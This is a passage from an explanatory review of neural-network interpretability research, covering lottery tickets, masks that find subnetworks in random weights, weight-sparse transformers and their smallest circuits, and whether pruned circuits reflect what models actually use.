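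*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) found that the original starting weights helped mainly because of their signs, which are hard to change through training. New random weights worked much better if each had the same sign as the weight it replaced. Even when all surviving weights in a layer were set to the same size, the ticket still trained well as long as they kept their original signs.

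### Rewinding in larger networks

The original procedure often failed in larger networks. Researchers found that it could work if they reset the surviving weights to their values a little way into training instead of at the very start. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, rewound a 50-layer image network, ResNet-50, to step 5,000. They compared it with other networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

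| Network | Share of weights removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | none | 76.8% |
| Ticket rewound to step 5,000 | 80% | 75.8% |
| Sparse network that moves its connections during training | 80% | 74.4% |
| Smaller dense network with about as many parameters | none | 72.0% |
| Sparse network trained from new random weights | 80% | 70.6% |

The ticket performs better than the other small networks but not quite as well as the full one. In another image network, VGG16, the ticket scored 0.1%, the same as guessing, so Evci and colleagues concluded that the lottery ticket hypothesis did not hold for VGG16.

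Rewinding also weakens the hypothesis. By step 5,000, the full network has already learned something, and the ticket starts with what it learned. A rewound ticket therefore shows only that a good small network was available early in training, not that one was present in the random weights.

Tickets also exist in language models, but the reduction in size can be smaller. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers that performed almost as well after losing a third of their size. Tickets have been disappointing as a way to save computation, since finding one usually means training the full network first. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) quotes Frankle as saying in 2023 that people should no longer be working on them as a research area. That judgment is about their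 usefulness for training, which is a separate question from what they reveal about large networks.

### Masks on untrained networks

A stronger claim is that some subnetworks need no training. Suppose a neuron in the lamp example has random weights of 0.9, 1.1, −0.8 and 0.7 on switches A to D, and a threshold of 1.5. It should fire exactly when A and B are both on, but it fires when only B and D are on (1.8) and doesn't fire when A, B and C are on (1.2). Removing the weights on C and D makes it correct in every case, without changing the weights on A and B.

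Zhou and colleagues found that removing some of the weights from an untrained network can make it accurate. With random weights, their digit-recognition network was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. When they applied a mask from magnitude pruning to those untrained weights, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. Keeping only large weights whose sign had not changed during training raised it to about 80%. They then kept the random weights fixed and trained only the mask. Their best version, which gave all the weights in a layer the same size, reached 98.0%, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights.

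"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" concludes that masking is a kind of training. Magnitude pruning mostly removes weights that were moving towards zero anyway, so setting them to zero completes a change that training had begun. To test this, the removed weights were frozen at their starting values instead of at zero, and the tickets usually did worse. The tickets did at least as well as the originals when only the removed weights that had moved towards zero were set to zero and the rest were frozen at their starting values.

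*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to ImageNet. Its method gives each weight a score, keeps the 30% with the highest scores in each layer, and trains only the scores. It found a subnetwork with 20.6 million untrained weights that was 73.3% accurate, as good as a standard trained network with 21.8 million weights. The full random network had 69 million weights and reached 78.1% when trained in the usual way. Wider random networks contained better subnetworks, even of the same size, because they offer more to choose from (there are about 10²⁹ ways to keep half of just 100 weights).

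Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved the stronger claim for ReLU networks. For any target network with bounded weights, a random network that is twice as deep and wide enough almost certainly contains a subnetwork with nearly the same outputs. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.3. The mask can keep two paths, each of which passes through one ReLU neuron:

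- One path has a weight of 0.6 before the neuron and 0.5 after it. It gives 0.3x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.
- The other has −0.6 before and −0.5 after. It gives 0.3x when x is negative and 0 otherwise.

Together they give 0.3x for every x. A wide random layer very likely contains weights close to these, and the mask removes the rest. The proof by Malach and colleagues needed a width that grows polynomially with the size of the target, but later proofs in the survey by Liu and colleagues need only a logarithmic factor of extra width.

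Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can find the best mask in every case, so the proof doesn't make the search easy. The proof also doesn't give a smaller network than the target, since the subnetwork needs the same number of weights, up to a constant factor. The proof depends on removing individual weights. Removing only whole neurons from a network with one hidden layer is much less powerful and cannot efficiently reproduce even a single ReLU neuron.

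This is a problem for interpretability because some methods for finding circuits also train a mask. If a researcher searches a large model for a subnetwork that performs a task, the search itself may supply the ability. A mask over 266,000 weights can hold up to 266,000 bits, which is plenty of room for an entire algorithm. The five weights of the smallest adder take only 160 bits at ordinary precision.

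Masks can also produce parts that look meaningful. *Concept-Monitor* (2023), which tracks what individual neurons respond to, found that pruning made some neurons in an untrained image network respond to simple concepts such as colours. A researcher who saw only the pruned network might reasonably think it had learned those concepts.

The same is possible in transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) made every layer of a translation model from the same random weights by applying a different mask each time. With trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token), the model scored 98% and 92% as high as ordinary trained transformers on two translation tests. On the first test, it scored 34.1 with trained embeddings and 29.5 without them.

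A good control is to run the same search on a network with random weights, or to search for a circuit that performs a nonsense task. If the search succeeds equally well in either case, finding a circuit in the trained model is weak evidence that the model uses it. Ablating the circuit in the full model is a further check.

### What a ticket preserves

Tickets from magnitude pruning are less open to this objection than masks trained for a task, because the network is trained in the ordinary way and its smallest weights are then removed. Evci and colleagues also found that a ticket starts in the same *basin of attraction* as the pruned network, so training from either tends to lead to the same solution. After training, the two gave very similar outputs. They concluded that tickets succeed by relearning the solution they were pruned from.

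Because a ticket relearns its parent's solution, it can be a better guide to the parent than other small networks are. But a ticket isn't independent of its parent, so finding the same mechanism in both doesn't show that small networks generally find that mechanism. Similar outputs are also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than similar steps, because networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, as the two methods for modular addition show.

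In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned ResNet-50 by the lottery-ticket method with rewinding, and compared 2,048 of its units with labelled pictures of colours, textures, objects and scenes. They counted a unit as interpretable if the area where it was most active and the area showing some concept overlapped by more than 5% of the two areas combined, which is a low threshold. The number of interpretable units hardly changed until only about 17% of the weights were left, and began to fall at about the same point as accuracy.

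Frankle and Bau found that pruning did not make networks easier to interpret. They had considered the possibility that it would, because unnecessary weights might obscure a simpler mechanism. The result is evidence against the idea that fewer parts mean a clearer mechanism, at least by the measure they used. But their method removes weights and keeps all the neurons, so it doesn't test the effect of having fewer neurons.

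The individual units were only partly stable. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept. That is about 56% of the originally interpretable units, so labels based on the pruned network would often be wrong for the full one.

Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, found larger changes. They fitted a simple classifier to each pruned network to estimate which concepts it relied on most. For house sparrows, the full network's top three were a grey breast, black upperparts and a mainly brown colour. When 23% of the weights were left, the top three were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. In a network that classified skin lesions, the top concepts for malignant lesions came to include a typical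 pigment network, which is not a clinical sign of malignancy.

The heavily pruned bird network was not a winning ticket, so these examples don't show that winning tickets use different concepts. With about 28% of the weights left, its accuracy had already dropped from 84.8% to 48%. Some of the lists had changed after only 10% of the weights were removed, but many bird features occur together, so small changes in the fitted classifier could reorder the lists. The study is better evidence against using overpruned networks to understand the original than against using winning tickets.

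### Families of features

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) uses a task whose features are known in advance, so we can see exactly what survives. The network must answer yes if all four inputs in at least one of several groups are on. A neuron can support a yes by having positive weights on all four inputs of a group. Bebchuk and Shavit call such a pattern a *code*. Neurons that count against a yes have a different code, with one positive weight and three negative ones.

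The inputs reach the neurons already mixed together, so the codes are not visible in the weights themselves. Suppose there are two inputs, x and y, and a neuron receives x + y and x − y with weights of 0.5 and −0.7. Its effective weight is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 on x and 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 on y. If a mask removes the second weight, both effective weights become 0.5, which creates a code, and the neuron now supports "x and y".

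This happens on a larger scale in one of their examples, in which the mask keeps a quarter of the first layer's weights:

| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network after training | 97.8% |
| The same trained weights with the mask | 72.5% |
| The starting weights with the mask, before retraining | 85.6% |
| The ticket after retraining | 96.3% |

The masked starting weights already contain many codes before any retraining, which helps explain how Zhou and colleagues got useful networks by masking alone. Retraining then finishes other codes that were nearly complete.

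To find out whether this depends on the mask, Bebchuk and Shavit compared tickets with random masks that kept the same number of weights. At the start, about 37% of neuron-and-group pairs were within one wrong sign of a code in both. But among the pairs that later became codes, 69% had started that close in the tickets, compared with only 55% with random masks. The tickets' advantage therefore comes from having near-codes in useful places, not from having more of them. The tickets also reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 73.6% with random masks and 77.1% for the full network.

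The codes do not always stay in the same neurons. In this comparison, the tickets recovered about 53% of the full network's codes in their original neurons, compared with 20% for random masks. Recovery was consistently higher when Bebchuk and Shavit counted codes that appeared in any neuron. They conclude that a ticket preserves families of features, but that the neuron carrying each one can change. One reason is crowding, since a neuron in superposition may already carry several codes. In the example above, one neuron would have ended up with four codes, and retraining moved one of them to a less crowded neuron.

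This fits Frankle and Bau's result, in which many units changed their concept while the total number of interpretable units stayed the same. It is another reason to compare networks by algorithm rather than by component. Evidence for large models is still limited because their features are not known in advance, and Bebchuk and Shavit compare their own result to curing cancer in mice.

### Why small networks are hard to train directly

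Training a small network from the start can fail badly even when the network is capable of the task, though it would be simpler than finding it inside a large one. Conway's Game of Life is an example. Each cell in a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

Two hidden ReLU neurons are enough to compute a cell's next state in Conway's Game of Life. Let n be the number of live neighbours, let c be 1 if the cell is alive and 0 otherwise, and let t = n + c/2 − 3. One neuron outputs t when t is positive, and the other outputs −t when t is negative, so their sum is |t|. This sum is at most 0.5 in the three cases where the cell should be alive next, and at least 1 in every other case. An output neuron with a threshold between 0.5 and 1 therefore gives the right answer.

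Training rarely finds such a solution. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, gave each network a million examples and counted it as successful only if it was always right. According to *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026), only 3 of the 64 smallest networks in that study learned to predict one step ahead. Networks needed to be three times as large, with 69 parameters, to succeed more than half the time. None of the smallest networks learned to predict two or more steps ahead.

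One possible explanation is Frankle and Carbin's untested conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that might work. As a rough estimate of how strong this effect could be, suppose a solution needs two suitable neurons, and any given pair has a 3/64 chance of succeeding. A network with two neurons has one pair, but a network with six has 15. If the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (61/64)¹⁵, or about 51%. This is close to what Springer and Kenyon found, but pairs that share a neuron are not independent, so the match may be luck.

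Other changes help too, so the number of subnetworks is probably not the whole explanation. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* reports that the rule is much easier to learn when the neurons use a polynomial activation instead of a ReLU. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), which trained only networks of the smallest size, found that a single well-chosen board could be enough to learn the rule. The smallest network that can be trained to learn the Game of Life therefore depends on the neurons and the training examples, as it did for addition.

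Sparse networks are also hard to train from the usual random weights, which are small because each neuron normally adds up many inputs. If the weights are scaled for 300 inputs and pruning leaves six, the variance of the neuron's total falls to a fiftieth of the intended value. After three such layers, it is 125,000 times too small, so training starts with hardly any signal. Evci and colleagues scaled each neuron's starting weights to the number of inputs it actually had. In a digit-recognition network with 98% of its weights removed, this raised accuracy from 11%, about the same as guessing, to 90%.

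This correction made no difference for ResNet-50, which has other ways to keep the signal at a useful size. It also doesn't explain why tickets work, since their learning signal was weak too.

### Skills that need broad training

A narrow skill may also be hard to learn from narrow data. Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied how to make a small model that has only one of a large model's skills. They found that some skills build on simpler ones, so a network may need to train on a broad range of tasks to learn a narrow skill efficiently. In such cases, a researcher who trains a small network only on the final skill could wrongly conclude that the skill needs a larger network.

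Pruning a broadly trained model down to one skill avoids this problem, but it is difficult to remove the other skills while keeping that one, because Michaud and colleagues found that a single component can contribute to several skills. They used a simple method that prunes components one after another, and say that a better one might separate skills more cleanly. They also didn't test whether some of their pruned models had lost the unwanted skills, so good performance on the narrow task doesn't show that those models are specific to it.

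Michaud and colleagues hope that even if a network's overall computation is complex, its computation on any one task is simpler. If intelligence instead depends on a single general algorithm, narrow models as strong as general ones may be hard to make. The search for minimal networks depends on the same question, because there is no small part to find if most of a large model is involved in every task.

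### A very simple capability in large language models

The simplest useful way to predict the next token is to look only at the current one, which is called a *bigram* prediction. After "Los", for example, "Angeles" is likely whatever came before. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for the parts of language models that can make these predictions. They froze the weights of models with up to about a billion parameters and trained a mask to select a small subset of weights that would imitate bigram probabilities.

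The subnetwork found in Pythia-1B has 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those the mask could remove. Its surprisal on each token, which is higher when the token was given a lower probability, had a correlation of 0.96 with that of a true bigram model. The full model's correlation was only 0.63, because it also uses earlier context. The best subnetworks stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights, regardless of the size of the full model, whereas the name-choosing circuits tended to have more parts in larger models.

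Most of the subnetwork's weights were in neuron layers, with the largest share in the first one. As in the full models, the subnetwork's first layer turned the residual stream sharply from representing the current token towards representing the next one. Random subnetworks of the same size did this much less.

Training a mask can create an ability that the network lacked, so Chang and Bergen also ran the search on random weights. With random layers but trained embeddings, the correlation was 0.986, compared with 0.987 for the fully trained model. When the embeddings were random too, it was 0.896. Much of what the subnetwork needs is therefore in the embeddings, and training the mask can produce the rest from random layers. The mask did not cover the embeddings, which contain roughly 200 million parameters in Pythia-1B, so this bigram predictor has far more than 1.4 million parameters.

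Chang and Bergen ran this control without any pressure to keep the mask small, and most masks kept about half the weights. The control therefore does not rule out the possibility that only trained layers contain a bigram subnetwork as small as 0.17%. Running the search on random layers with the same limit on size would settle this.

The ablations are better evidence that the trained model uses these weights. Without the bigram subnetwork, the full model was much worse at predicting text and only repeated one common token. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also trained a mask to keep the model's predictions as accurate as possible, and the weights it kept included 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

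These results show that the weights are important, but they don't show that the full model first makes a bigram prediction and then improves it. In the full model, these weights may do something more general, such as converting the residual stream into the form that later layers use, and they may make bigram predictions only when the rest of the model is removed. Chang and Bergen do not claim that language models make hidden bigram predictions. They suggest using the subnetwork as a base, adding other circuits one at a time and checking whether each changes the predictions as expected.

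## Weight-sparse language models and their smallest circuits

Even a tiny share of a large model's weights can be too many to read. Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetwork, for example, has 1.4 million. Another approach is to train a language model with so few connections that its circuits are small enough to draw. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in November 2025 with models that write Python code. One circuit has only nine connections, and another helped the researchers predict the model's mistakes. The models themselves are not small, however. They have many neurons for their number of connections and are very expensive to train.

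### Training with few connections

The models are transformers much like GPT-2, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token. After each training step, the program keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing those furthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, it keeps about one weight in a thousand.

Suppose a matrix can keep only its two largest weights by magnitude, currently 0.5 and −0.3. If an update raises a third weight from 0 to 0.1, the program resets it to 0. That weight can replace the −0.3 only if it becomes larger in magnitude in a single step, so connections are hard to change once most weights are zero. This may be why training worked better when the researchers started with a dense model and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training.

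Two other choices affect the circuits. Only the largest quarter of the activations pass through each point where the researchers might later cut the network. The model also has a separate table of bigram predictions, so it doesn't use its few weights on them. This table is dense, with about 4.2 million entries for a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, but each entry has an obvious meaning.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

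Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it chooses between `in` and a colon, depending on whether a loop began with `for` or `while`.

In these circuits, a *node* can be a neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These parts are much smaller than those in the circuit for choosing names in GPT-2 small, where a whole attention head counts as one part.

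To find a small circuit, the researchers train a mask that gives each node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, its activation stays fixed at its average over the training text. As in Chang and Bergen's search, training adjusts only the mask, here to minimize

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets how heavily size counts. An on-off switch has no slope for training to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Afterwards, the researchers find the number of nodes at which the task loss is 0.15. At that loss, the circuit gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%, on a geometric average.

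"Smallest" here means the smallest circuit the search found. The search was sensitive to its settings, so the researchers made 256 attempts for each combination of model and task. They still had to remove some unnecessary nodes by hand from the circuits they studied most closely.

### Closing a string

After `print("hello`, the next token should be `")` and not `')`. The model treats the opening parenthesis and quotation mark as one token, and its circuit works in three steps:

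1. In the first neuron layer, one neuron is active for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key. The query at the last token is always about the same, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value. It copies this to the last token, where a positive number raises the score of `")` and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

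The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that these connections are enough to do the task when the rest of the model is removed, and that the model fails without them.

Unlike an induction head, this circuit needs only one attention layer, because the head can detect the opening mark without information about the tokens before it.

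Gao and colleagues also tested their simplification that the head's query is constant. On all kinds of code, replacing the query with a constant raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as removing it did, so the query is close to constant, though not exactly.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some of its nodes have the same meaning in all kinds of code. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, so most of the model's circuits are probably harder to understand.

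### Counting brackets

In another task, the model has to close a list with `]` or, if the list is inside another list, with `]]`. In the circuit for this, one attention head attends about equally to all the tokens so far. This gives it the average of a signal that is high at every opening bracket, rather than a running count of open brackets. A second head raises the score of `]]` if this average is above a threshold.

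The average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.08:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` |
| List inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` (wrong) |
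| Long list inside a list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. On long lists, the errors closely followed the strength of the averaged signal. These successful predictions are good evidence that they understood the mechanism, because few people would guess that a model closes brackets wrongly just because a list is long.

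The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Studying a small circuit in a sparse model had therefore helped predict a surprising weakness in dense models, as the search for minimal networks is meant to do. This result doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, because several different circuits could fail in the same way. Attention weights always add up to 1, so any head that spreads its attention widely gives each bracket less weight as the text gets longer.

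The bracket circuit is also less simple than its published size of seven nodes and four edges suggests. Gao and colleagues removed some parts that seemed redundant and strengthened others to compensate. For example, they left out a later attention layer that amplifies the averaged signal. Replacing the amplified signal with a fixed multiple of the original did about a sixth as much damage to the model's general predictions as removing the signal did, so the layer is mostly but not entirely redundant. In all, the seven-node description omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

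The paper describes a third circuit only in outline. It tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, so that the model can continue with `.add` or `+=`. When the code contains `current = set()`, one head copies the variable's name to the `set()` token. When the name appears again later, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type. An induction head works in nearly the same two steps, except that here the first head attends back past the equals sign instead of to the previous token. The resemblance gives some reason to hope that the same mechanisms recur in different models.

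### Few connections, many neurons

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same overall loss. Part of this difference arises because the search removes nodes, not edges, so every weight between two remaining nodes counts toward the circuit's size. If ten nodes feed into ten others in a dense model, all 100 edges between them count, even if most do almost nothing. A search that removed edges directly might find a smaller difference.

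Reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Gao and colleagues got both smaller circuits and a more capable model by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons, so each neuron has half as many connections on average and less opportunity to take part in unrelated tasks.

Minimizing the number of nonzero weights can therefore conflict with minimizing width. With a fixed number of connections, a narrower model has more of them per neuron. Minimizing width may produce a network that is smaller but harder to understand, as McCracken and colleagues found when narrower networks for modular addition mixed their frequencies.

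The wider model contains more information because the positions of its nonzero weights take more bits to specify. Locating a million weights among 100 million possible positions takes about 8 bits per weight, and locating them among a billion takes about 11. The wider model is therefore larger by description length, even though it has no more nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether they could replace each node's activation with just two values, on and off. This generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, which have larger circuits, so the smallest circuits are not the simplest in every way. Two values may not be enough when a signal's strength carries information, as the averaged signal's does in the bracket circuit.

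### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on irregular patterns. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

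They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense model. A *bridge* has an encoder, which translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates it back. They placed a bridge before every attention layer and every neuron layer, and trained the bridges and the sparse model together so that mixtures of the two models would also work. If the dense model processes a text through its first few layers and the sparse model takes over from there, the final prediction should match the dense model's. The same applies if the sparse model goes first and the dense model takes over.

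Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one number in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model, which had four layers:

- In the first test, the text contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to the value it has for a single one. After translation, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.
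- In the second, the code ended in `return True`, which a new line should follow. They changed a signal to the value it has after `while True`, which needs a colon. The dense model became more likely to output a colon, but the effect was weaker.

These results show that the dense model's activations contain the two pieces of information and that its later layers use them, but not how the model computes them. Even if the dense model used 50 neurons to identify the quotation mark where the sparse model uses two, a bridge could still translate the result and the steering would still work. The sparse model was also trained to match this dense model, so the match is not evidence that separately trained models would agree. A stricter test would use the sparse circuit to predict which connections the dense model needs, and then ablate them.

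Gao and colleagues have two plans for larger models. One is to train a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and list the circuit motifs those models share, so that researchers know what to look for in the most capable models. The other is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of cases, such as deception.

The first plan depends on sparse and dense models sharing motifs, and there is still little direct evidence that they do. Sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models that start from different random weights, but this is a similarity only in their outputs.

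### Individual weights, active neurons and factored matrices

In a sparse model, each weight might be simple enough to explain by itself. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this with an automated method. They removed sampled weights one at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a verb of speech". To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance when the weight was restored only where the rule applied, and at most 25% when it was restored everywhere else. The rule also had to work on new text and apply to no more than half of all tokens.

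| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The two story models from Drori's replication are the fairest comparison because they share a design. Sparsity clearly helps, but only 15% of the nonzero weights in the best model have a reliable short rule. That share rises to about a quarter for the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models.

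Researchers can also limit how many neurons are *active* instead of how many weights are nonzero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer, of which only the eight most active can affect any token. Its weights are dense. A language model wrote descriptions of some neurons and then used them to judge whether each neuron would respond to a new text. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 67% for one of the same width. (Guessing would score 50%.)

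Circuits in this model are small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons are enough to give "eat" 95% of its normal probability. In 15 other examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons. But these circuits are narrower than those Gao and colleagues found for whole tasks, because each explains one prediction for one text.

Korznikov and colleagues built the model mainly to test methods for taking dense models apart. One popular method is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. In most models nobody knows whether those features are real, but this model's true parts are known. They matched the autoencoder's features only moderately well, with an average similarity of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A *transcoder*, which learns to turn a layer's inputs into its outputs,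 scored 0.71.

Korznikov and colleagues also used the testbed to measure how width and sparsity trade off. They trained 35 versions and found that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss. When they trained a narrower, dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 neurons that had been separate in the sparse layer.

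*Sparse weight decomposition* avoids training a new model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated a dense model's weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

A row of new units sits between A and B. Each unit takes in a few numbers and affects a few others. Researchers can rank these units by their effect on a task and ablate them like neurons. The method sets A and B so that their product works well on typical activations. It needs less than 1% of the data a transcoder needs for a similarly accurate replacement.

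The resulting circuits generally had fewer connections than equally accurate circuits from the other methods. Yan and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix in the largest. They replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices at once only in GPT-2 small, where they also had to fine-tune the nonzero weights. The method can therefore make connections sparse in part of a large model with little compute, but nobody has yet used it to describe a large model's complete circuit.

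### Are dense models already sparse?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption behind all these methods that the neurons of an ordinary dense model are hard to use as they are. It examines how Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model from Meta, makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and without them the preference almost disappeared. Circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders were no smaller.

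Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured a layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring each neuron before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way to estimate each neuron's importance removed the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that identify a city's state as an intermediate step when the model names that state's capital. Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

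This is compatible with the sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues found, because they counted individual weights, including those in attention heads, while Arora and colleagues counted only neurons and left the attention heads working normally. Each of the 200 neurons in Llama has thousands of connections, so a circuit can have few neurons and still be too complicated to draw.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a dense model from Alibaba, have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. The exact share depends on what counts as one job and how far weak activations are considered. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

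In the essay, Cammarata also reports training versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and finding that the smaller ones did not mix unrelated concepts. Their neurons represented broader concepts instead, so a small model might have one neuron for cars where a large model has several for different kinds of car. If language models behave the same way, shrinking one would give a coarser version of the large model's mechanism. This is more hopeful than the result from Korznikov and colleagues, whose dense neurons each combined about 150 sparse ones. However, their dense layer had to imitate an existing wide layer, while Cammarata's small models could learn their own concepts.

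Other evidence partly supports Cammarata. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a model in which each token passes through only some groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, but some had several unrelated ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A single fact usually involved many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to it.

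Larger models may still have more parts to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token if their loss could rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These neurons support everything the model predicts about a token, so the figures are consistent with a circuit of 200 neurons for one grammatical choice. But they suggest that explaining all of a large model's behaviour would take far more work than explaining all of a small model's, even if every neuron were clear.

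If most neurons in dense models have one main function, researchers no longer need to shrink a model, or train a sparse one, just to get parts they can understand. They could study the large model directly, which would avoid the question of whether a small one works the same way. Small and sparse models would still be useful for testing methods and for studying the connections between parts, which remain difficult to understand even when the parts are clear.

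*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, shows how difficult it can be to rewrite a dense model as a small sparse network. The study rewrote a one-layer dense model with 2.9 million parameters as direct connections between more understandable parts, which produced about 331 million connections. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. But the remaining 15% still amounted to about 50 million connections, 17 times the model's parameter count. A better choice of parts might reduce that number.

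## Whether a pruned circuit is what the model used

Masks can find useful circuits even in networks with random weights, so a search for a small circuit may produce a mechanism that the model never used. In February 2026, Jacob Drori found that this often happens with the method of Gao and colleagues. A stricter test leads to much larger circuits. Some researchers have instead started retraining models so that a small circuit actually performs the task.

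### Four small models and three tasks

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained four two-layer transformers on two billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, with a width of 128 and 1.4 million weights. The other three had widths of 1,024, 3,072 and 4,096 and kept one weight in 64, 200 and 500, which left them with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. Drori then searched each model for circuits that perform three tasks:

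| Task | Example | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "when mia was at the park, she" | The gender of the name |
| Two names | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | The gender of the first name |
| Punctuation | "why do you want that key?" | Whether the sentence is a question |

Gao and colleagues' main results mostly held up. On the pronoun and two-name tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

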